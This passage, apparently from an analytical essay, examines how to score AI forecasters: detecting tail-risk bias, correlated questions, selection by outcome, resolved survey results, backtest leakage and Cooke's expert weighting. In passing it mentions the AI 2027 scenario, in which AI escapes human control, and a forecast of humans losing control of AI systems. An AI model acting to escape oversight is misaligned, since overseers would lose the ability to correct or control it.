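Narayanan and Kapoor take this argument much further with a thought experiment in an essay for AI as Normal Technology. Two forecasters, F and G, each answer their own set of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always states the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

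A footnote gives the reasoning. G's floor is *ε*, here 0.01, and F and G follow different rules on only a fraction *ε* of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order *ε* under the log score and *ε*² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order *ε*² and *ε*³ respectively. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the standard deviation of an average over *N* questions is about √(0.1/*N*). For F's advantage to exceed this standard deviation, *N* must be at least of order 1/*ε*⁴ for the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score.

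These estimates leave out constants that would raise them to about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor did not exaggerate the difficulty of the contest they describe.

In this comparison, however, the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may score better by luck. Nearly all of this noise comes from the 99% of questions on which G follows the same rule as F. An assessor who can choose the questions would give both forecasters the same ones, which would cancel out this luck. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out that case, so the following arithmetic is not theirs.

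When the true probability is 1% or more, F and G now state the same number about the same event and get the same score. The difference is exactly zero. When the true probability *p* is below *ε*, F's expected advantage under the log score is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)]

Averaged over all questions, this comes to about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025, the same as before. The variance is what changes. It now comes almost entirely from the few rare events that do happen, when F loses ln(*ε*/*p*) to G, and it also works out at about *ε*²/4. The sample-size formula then gives

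*N* ≈ 1.645² × (*ε*²/4) / (*ε*²/4)² = 2.71 × 4/*ε*² ≈ 108,000

Under the Brier score, the average advantage is *ε*³/3 and the variance is about *ε*⁴/3, so *N* ≈ 2.71 × 3/*ε*², or about 81,000. Both figures are a little low because the formula assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve. A record of this size would contain only four or five of the rare events that matter, so the distribution is lopsided. Correcting for this raises the figures to about 140,000 and 100,000.

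| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same questions, counting only events below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The last row matters most in practice, because an assessor can leave out the other 99% of the questions, which contribute nothing. To check a suspicion that a forecaster never goes below 1%, the assessor needs somewhat more than a thousand independent questions about very unlikely events. Writing that many is a lot of work, but "undetectable" is too strong, because the AI agents of Bosse and colleagues have already written more than that on current affairs.

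Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about forecasters who overestimate tail risks by orders of magnitude, such as someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If this person says 1% about 300 independent events and none of them happens, the record is strong evidence against 1%, since the chance of seeing no events would be just under 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if 1% were correct.

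Wrong rulings could spoil the test, though, because G's floor will look justified if a judge mistakenly rules "yes" on one in a hundred of these questions.

For AI catastrophe, most of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds. Nobody can write a thousand independent questions about AI catastrophes that will resolve within a few years. We could ask about a thousand unlikely floods, coups and bankruptcies instead, and we might learn that F estimates small probabilities better than G in those fields. But this wouldn't show that the skill carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does.

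They also argue that scoring pushes estimates of rare risks upwards. Because the log score infinitely penalises a mistaken 0%, they think it rational for an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of her range. As they put it more accurately in a footnote, a proper score rewards her for stating the mean of her range. If she finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible as the true chance, her best report is 0.505%, about half the higher figure but about fifty times the lower one. She hasn't exaggerated, but a reader who sees only "0.5%" won't know that she found 0.01% just as plausible as 1%.

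### Questions that share a trend

All these numbers are correct only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI progress seldom are. Suppose there are ten questions, each on whether AI systems will pass a certain score on a different benchmark by the end of the year. An optimist gives each a 70% chance, a pessimist gives each 30%, and all ten come out "yes". If the questions were independent, the likelihood ratio would be (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1 in the optimist's favor. But perhaps one strong model passed all ten thresholds, and without it all ten answers would have been "no". If so, the ten answers count as a single outcome, and the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

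Real cases lie somewhere between. Correlation weakens a set of questions just as it weakens an index. If the score differences on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the questions are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8, and no number of further questions of the same kind could bring the total above 2. Even a correlation of 0.02 would limit the total to 50, which is only just enough to separate the forecaster who says 20% from the one who says 40%.

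Repeating a question has a similar effect. Suppose two forecasters state every month what they think the best score on some benchmark will be in a year's time. Each forecast covers eleven of the same twelve months as the one before it, so a single breakthrough can spoil or vindicate a whole run of them. Lerch and colleagues compare forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which works on the differences between paired scores and can allow for this overlap. For forecasts *k* steps ahead, one version of the test estimates the variance of the differences as

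*γ*₀ + 2(*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + … + *γ*ₖ₋₁)

where *γ*₀ is their ordinary variance and *γ*ⱼ is the covariance between differences *j* steps apart. If the covariance falls in a straight line to zero over twelve months, the total is 12*γ*₀. Five years of monthly forecasts, 60 in all, are then worth about five independent ones.

### Predicting that nothing will happen

A short record also makes people who always predict "no change" look more accurate than they are. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other great catastrophe. It takes 50 years on average for one to happen, and by then, he writes, people who said 2% will have a worse record than people who said roughly 0%.

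Until a pandemic occurs, a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than one who says 2%. After 49 years without a pandemic, the 2% forecaster has a total Brier penalty of 0.0196 and the 0% forecaster has none. If a pandemic comes in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1.00, so the 2% forecaster moves narrowly ahead. Under the log score, the 2% forecaster's lead is infinite. But few assessors will wait 50 years. If 2% is the correct annual probability, there is an 82% chance that no pandemic occurs in the first ten years and the 0% forecaster still leads. That lead is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.22, and an assessor who works this out in advance will give it little weight.

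Giving extra weight to the extreme outcomes we care about most can favour the worse forecast when few of those outcomes are observed. In one simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common. They compared a forecast that gave extremes too little probability with another that was closer to the truth, using scores that counted only the region above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, fewer observations lay above it, and the tests increasingly favoured the worse forecast. When there are no observations in the region, the scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast that put less there scores better.

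Forecasters may also learn to predict little change without noticing that they do so. Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-range questions but perhaps a bad one for long-range questions. He also thinks forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation. If so, they owe their good records partly to having practised when technology was changing slowly.

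### Judging people by the surprises

After a surprise, people look for those who predicted it. If we examine forecasts only when something extreme has happened, always predicting it becomes a good strategy, and careful forecasters look incompetent. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

In the simplest simulation by Lerch and colleagues, three forecasters predict a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance, which explains a third of the variation. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better in every column, including the log score, whose sign Lerch and colleagues reverse.

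| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes. This is because most very high outcomes owe a lot to luck, which even the perfect forecaster could not foresee. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's forecasts average 0.67 and the extremist's average 3.17, so the extremist tends to be slightly closer. The effect disappears if the quantity is highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then foresees most of the extremes. Few people would claim that AI progress is that predictable.

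Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If a judge scores only the events that happened, a forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and states *p* expects a Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)², which is lowest at *p* = 1 whatever she believes.

Some evidence suggests that economists' reputations suffer from this. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and field data to argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. The field data came from a Wall Street Journal survey that asked about 50 economists for forecasts every six months. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to a newspaper account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Between July 2002 and July 2005,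 the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts, and the highest proportion of them, had by far the worst record overall. Three years of half-yearly surveys is a short record, so this analyst's last place could be partly bad luck. The simulation and the formal model are better reasons to expect the pattern than this one case.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict a wildly successful disruptive technology, and that we may end up giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks".

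Forecasters of fast AI progress now receive praise whenever a model passes a test years earlier than most people expected. In a hypothetical set of 100 independent questions about possible jumps in AI capability over a year, an enthusiast gives every jump an 80% chance and a cautious forecaster gives every jump 20%. Twenty of the jumps happen. Commentators write only about those 20, on which the enthusiast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the cautious forecaster 0.64 (lower is better). Over all 100 questions, including the 80 jumps that didn't happen, the enthusiast scores 0.52 and the cautious forecaster 0.16.

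Over the full list, the forecaster who was closer to the actual pace of progress gets the better score. If 70 of the 100 jumps had happened, that would have been the enthusiast, with 0.22 against the cautious forecaster's 0.46, so the example doesn't show that enthusiasts are wrong about AI. Selecting only the failures would be just as misleading as selecting only the successes. Anyone who judges AI forecasters only by failed predictions of human-level AI will give the highest rank to whoever always said "not yet".

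The remedy for selecting questions by their outcomes is to score every question on a list written beforehand. In the XPT, experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, and superforecasters gave 2.3%, so the win favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The organisers chose that question in advance, so it is fair evidence, but it is only one of the 38 that had resolved by September 2025, and someone who quotes it alone has selected it because the result was surprising.

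An assessor can still concentrate on big surprises by deciding beforehand what counts as big. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, did this for weather forecasts made by AI models. An earlier study had looked at cases where the weather broke a local record and found that AI models underestimated the extremes, more so when the margin was wider. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern, because the study selected its cases by outcome. They took their thresholds from the records of 1979 to 2021 and then scored every eligible forecast for 2022, whether or not the weather crossed the threshold, so false alarms also counted against a model. For AI progress, the list could include, for every benchmark in a named collection, the question of whether the best score will double within a year.

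In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster said and comparing each group with what happened. We would collect every event to which the enthusiast gave about 80% and count how many happened. Grouping by outcome instead makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look biased. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts its average sales. If we pick out only the items that did not sell on a given day, every forecast above zero will look too high. If we pick out only the AI milestones that no system reached by the deadline, a forecaster will look too optimistic about every one to which she gave more than 0%, even if her probabilities were exactly right.

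## How AI forecasts that have resolved turned out

An assessor can start scoring once they have a list of questions fixed in advance and an outcome for each. Comparing forecasters' raw average scores is rarely fair, because they usually answer different questions, some harder than others. Suppose Anna has an average Brier score of 0.05 and Ben has 0.15. If other people averaged 0.04 on Anna's questions and 0.22 on Ben's, Ben did better than the others who answered his questions, while Anna did worse than those who answered hers. A common way to adjust for difficulty is to subtract the average score on a question from the forecaster's score, then divide by the standard deviation of all scores on that question.

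This adjustment only ranks forecasters against one another, and the whole group may have done badly. The assessor therefore also needs to compare them with a baseline, a mechanical forecast that takes no skill. One baseline, "no change", assumes that quantities will stay the same and that unusual events won't happen. Another, trend extrapolation, assumes that recent growth will continue.

The assessor should also fix the baseline beforehand, because "the trend" can mean several things. If the best score on a benchmark rose from 2% to 10% last year, adding another 8 points gives 18% for next year. If the odds of solving a problem instead grow by the same factor each year, they go from 0.020 to 0.111 to 0.605, which gives 38%. Benchmark scores often follow the S-shaped curve that this second calculation assumes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the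 writer Benjamin Todd (2026) attributes some of his own low forecasts to overlooking this pattern, in which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The last step is to report how much of the result could be luck, and the record of Metaculus shows why this matters. In an older analysis, three Metaculus staff members scored the site's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number or date. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A version that gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

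The 64 yes-or-no questions drew 10,497 forecasts, but the sample size for judging the average score is 64. If the scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is typical for forecasts of 20% or 30%, the average has a standard error of 0.2/√64 = 0.025. The community's lead of 0.043 is then about 1.7 standard errors, which is fair but not overwhelming evidence of skill, and the evidence is weaker if the questions are correlated. The analysis also found by simulation that a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record is compatible with perfect calibration but can't establish it.

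Always answering 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who answered 30% to all of them would score 0.21 and roughly match the community. She would need to guess that share in advance, but she could base a good guess on earlier questions.

For the numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of the forecasts "the answer will be below *x*" over every possible *x*. The community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 scored by a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. Resampling the questions closed that gap less than 0.1% of the time, so luck almost certainly doesn't explain it. But an even spread ignores the current value, which anyone can look up. The analysis therefore shows that the community knew something about AI, but not whether it forecast better than extrapolating the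 trend would have. Metaculus also averaged each forecast's score over the time a question was open, so the results mix early forecasts with some made shortly before the answer was known.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used the harder baselines to score the 38 XPT questions (of 172) that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A difference of that size would put a typical member of the best group at about the 57th percentile of the worst. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

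Individual forecasters did not beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extrapolated the trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that the participants had nothing useful to say about subjects that change faster.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation. It's easiest to see why combining helps with the mean, for which an exact rule holds:

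Brier score of the mean forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

If three people forecast 10%, 30% and 50% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.517, while their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.490. The improvement of 0.027 equals the variance of the three forecasts and would be the same if the event didn't happen. Averaging forecasts therefore helps most when people disagree, but it can't remove an error they all share.

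Most of them did share one on AI. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that occurred. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
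| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Four surprising results are harder to attribute to chance than one. If we treat each group as one forecaster and the four results as independent, superforecasters gave the combination a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and experts about 1 in 500. The results surely share a trend, so they aren't independent. But a combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, so superforecasters gave it at most a 2.3% chance and experts at most 8.6%, however closely the results are linked.

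The comparison between the groups also depends on whether the questions are independent. If they are, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 65 to 1. If the four results were really one surprise, it would be between 2 and 4 to 1.

Including the Olympiad question also biases the record towards fast progress. It asked what year AI would win gold, so it resolved in 2025 only because AI won. If AI had fallen short, the question would still be open and would not be among the 38. An assessor can avoid this bias by scoring every date question at fixed checkpoints, such as "by the end of 2025", whether or not the event has happened. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because they asked how high scores would go. On those three alone, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, which still suggests that both groups underestimated progress.

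Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

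The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. The two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions partly because of the mix of subjects. The experts would probably have done better than the superforecasters if there had been twice as many questions about AI benchmarks and none about hydrogen.

### Forecasts for 2025

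A later survey covered a shorter period and a more enthusiastic group. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

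| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
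| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The "no change" baseline, which individual XPT participants couldn't beat, would have done badly here. On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, it would have missed by 26 to 48 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1 to 20. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24%, which gave some late respondents an advantage. A "no change" forecast starting from 24% would still have missed by nearly 17 points.

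These respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so they were not consistently too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she made her forecast about a week before o3 was announced.

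Revenue was a much bigger miss, and the survey itself may have caused part of it. The $4.7 billion that it gave as a starting point used OpenAI's figure for August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent took the survey's figure and multiplied it, the implied growth was 16/4.7, or 3.4 times. Actual growth was 30.4/6.4, or 4.8 times. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, and we can split that factor in two:

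30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.40) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

About half of the error, on a logarithmic scale, would then come from the outdated starting point and half from expecting too little growth. Cotra, who predicted about $17 billion, says she probably made the same mistake by multiplying the figure in the survey. To learn from a miss, forecasters need to know how much of it came from their own judgment rather than the data they were given.

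Respondents also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. Public concern about AI and AI companies' revenue are both "real-world impacts", but respondents overestimated the first and underestimated the second.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. The institute has announced that the panel will continue through 2028. In the June 2026 wave, panelists also updated their forecasts on a question from the first survey, which lets assessors see how people revise their views as well as how accurate they are.

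LEAP's best-known miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low, and the score predicted for 2030 came about five years early.

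The surprise looks smaller when counted in problems. The 33% came from problems published in the third quarter of 2025, and later sets may be harder. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. An expert who said 14% was predicting about two. A 95% interval around a score of 5 out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. That is still above 14%, but luck could account for much of the difference, particularly when the question counts only the best model. Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, which on a set of 15 would be three more problems than the Institute's figure.

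Todd, a member of the panel, compares several other forecasts with what has happened since. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it passed three hours in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and it was $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was already 94% in September 2026, though part of that rise may come from Epoch's correction of faulty problems in June.

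Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, but the timing of his review biases the evidence toward that conclusion. He was writing in October about forecasts for December. By then a forecast could already have been shown to be too low, but not too high, because a best score can't fall and revenue rarely does in an industry growing this fast. Todd says his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be an overestimate, but it can't be counted as one until the year ends. A fair tally has to wait until all the December questions close, and will probably still contain more underestimates than overestimates, since several thresholds were passed months early.

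Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies, whom he calls only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected to happen within six months took six to 18 months. A forecast that is off by up to a factor of three seems more than a little optimistic, and the error would matter a great deal to someone preparing for the event.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has held up better than most forecasts. It describes month by month how AI could come to automate AI research and then escape human control. Todd, citing the Project's own grading, says events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic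 was earning about $65 billion.

A single figure for pace is hard to interpret. A scenario gives one path without probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score, and the pace figure depends on which events the graders pick and how they weight them. If they average only over milestones that have already happened, they leave out the slowest ones. The most disputed claim in *AI 2027* is still untested, because it concerns how much progress will speed up once AI does most of the research. Someone who expected steady progress without that speedup could have predicted the same first 18 months.

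Some forecasts can't be scored yet because the results are unconfirmed. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, but mathematicians have not formally validated the proof, and validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the median forecast was almost three decades too late.

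### Testing a trend on the past

A forecaster with an explicit model can use a backtest to get a first estimate of the model's errors without waiting for its forecasts to resolve. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the model only to data from before that date, and compares the model's forecasts with what happened next.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods using 38 language models, which they sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time after fitting it to all the earlier groups.

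The method they went on to use has two steps. The first predicts a leading model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The second turns the rating into a benchmark score:

rating = *c* × date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × rating + *b*))

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve in the date, the same shape that the simplest method fits directly. The two-step method can use more data, because every model helps to show how ratings relate to scores, while only record-setting models can show how the record changes over time. In the backtest, the typical error (the root mean square) on leading models was 0.125 with the direct method and 0.095 with two steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the rating with a weighted combination of other benchmark scores reduced the error to 0.082, but Pimpale and colleagues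 chose the rating because nearly every leading model had one.

They then forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, about 11 months ahead. The AI Digest survey covered the same benchmarks, so we can compare the model's forecasts with people's forecasts and with the actual scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Trend model | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
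| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two model forecasts assume that the AI model runs with the best publicly known software around it. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% and 55% for models in a simple setup of their own, but record scores can't be used to test those forecasts. For RE-Bench, they had only results from a modest setup, which partly explains the low forecast. The RE-Bench outcome is also imperfect because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

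A curve fitted to dates and ratings did slightly better than the median of several hundred people on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but far worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their curve might be too conservative because it did not account for the new practice of letting AI models reason for longer before answering. It put a RE-Bench score of 1 at around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date falls inside that interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years.

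The error on Cybench was 16 points, well above the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points. One such miss proves little, but we should expect larger errors when forecasting this far ahead. Some of the backtest's windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods.

A backtest can also make a method look better than it is because later knowledge leaks into it. Pimpale and colleagues blocked one leak by building their combination of benchmark scores only from data available at each past date, and by leaving out the benchmark they were trying to predict. Other leaks are harder to stop. If someone compares six methods on the same past data and picks the best, its score will partly reflect luck. Benchmarks still in use today are a selected group, because people have stopped using some of those that models mastered quickly or never improved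 on. Data can also be revised later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures that an investor would have seen. A backtest that uses today's corrected FrontierMath scores would have the same problem.

Leaks of later information are worst when the forecaster is a language model. Suppose we ask one in 2025 to pretend that it is 2021 and forecast whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If we include only questions with known answers, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Search engines also leak later information. When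 Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. They also suggest assuming that a model may contain information from as late as its release date, rather than its stated knowledge cutoff. The safest check is still a live test. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims from backtests that language models match the best human forecasters. It reports that AI systems trailed professional forecasters in live contests for four successive quarters, by a statistically significant margin in three.

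### Forecasts of harm

Very few of the resolved forecasts are about harm from AI. The 38 XPT questions covered AI benchmarks and other measures of progress, energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but none covered damage done by AI systems. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems in 2026. If that doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio favoring her forecast over a 5% forecast will be 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence that hers was better.

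The nearest thing to a resolved harm forecast comes from the AI Digest survey, in which respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasters' skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

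Epoch AI attributes the forecasting error on biological and similar risks to respondents' doubts that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training. This correction is useful, but it concerns what a model could help someone do. The risk levels also depend on how OpenAI tests its models and how cautious it chooses to be, so the company could raise a level even if no one had been hurt, or leave it unchanged after an accident.

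## Using accuracy on near-term questions to weight long-range forecasts

Almost no forecasts of harm from AI have resolved, so an assessor might judge forecasters by their record on other questions. For example, if someone accurately forecast benchmark scores for 2025, the assessor would give more weight to her forecast of the chance of extinction by 2100.

Accuracy on near-term questions justifies giving a forecaster's long-range forecasts more weight only if it comes from lasting skill, rather than from luck or a general outlook that happened to suit those years. Enough questions must have resolved to tell skill from luck. The near-term and long-range questions must also depend on similar causes. Someone may know how fast AI test scores rise but have no idea whether a government would shut down a dangerous system.

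The research that identified the first superforecasters could meet the last of these conditions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that the Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters after seasons that lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions each. They advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people and keep the top 2%.

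However, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers built that record on events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the methods that improved those forecasts to help less as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested superforecasters on extreme risks. Superforecasters have therefore shown that they can tell a 30% event from a 60% one, but not a 0.38% event from a 3% one.

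### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model of structured expert judgment, a method for turning experts' track records into weights. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) put it. An expert who gives 90% intervals is claiming that the true answer will fall inside them nine times out of ten, and an analyst can test that claim.

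The analyst first writes "seed" questions from the experts' field, usually about ten (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each seed question and each question of interest, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

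The analyst then counts how many true answers fell into each bin. If *s*ᵢ is the share in bin *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability the expert gave it, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

For an expert whose probabilities are right, 2*NI* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities were almost certainly wrong.

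An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the range of possible answers that bin *i* covers, the score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. It is 0 for someone who spreads probability evenly over the range, and rises as the intervals get narrower. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the two scores combine into an overall score, which gives the expert's weight. The overall score is the product of the two, except that experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

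Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about percentages, so every answer lies between 0 and 100. To keep the arithmetic short, assume all three give a median of 50 on every question and differ only in how sure they are. The cut-off for calibration is 0.05.

| Expert | 90% interval | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
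| A | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 70% |
| B | 35 to 65 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 30% |
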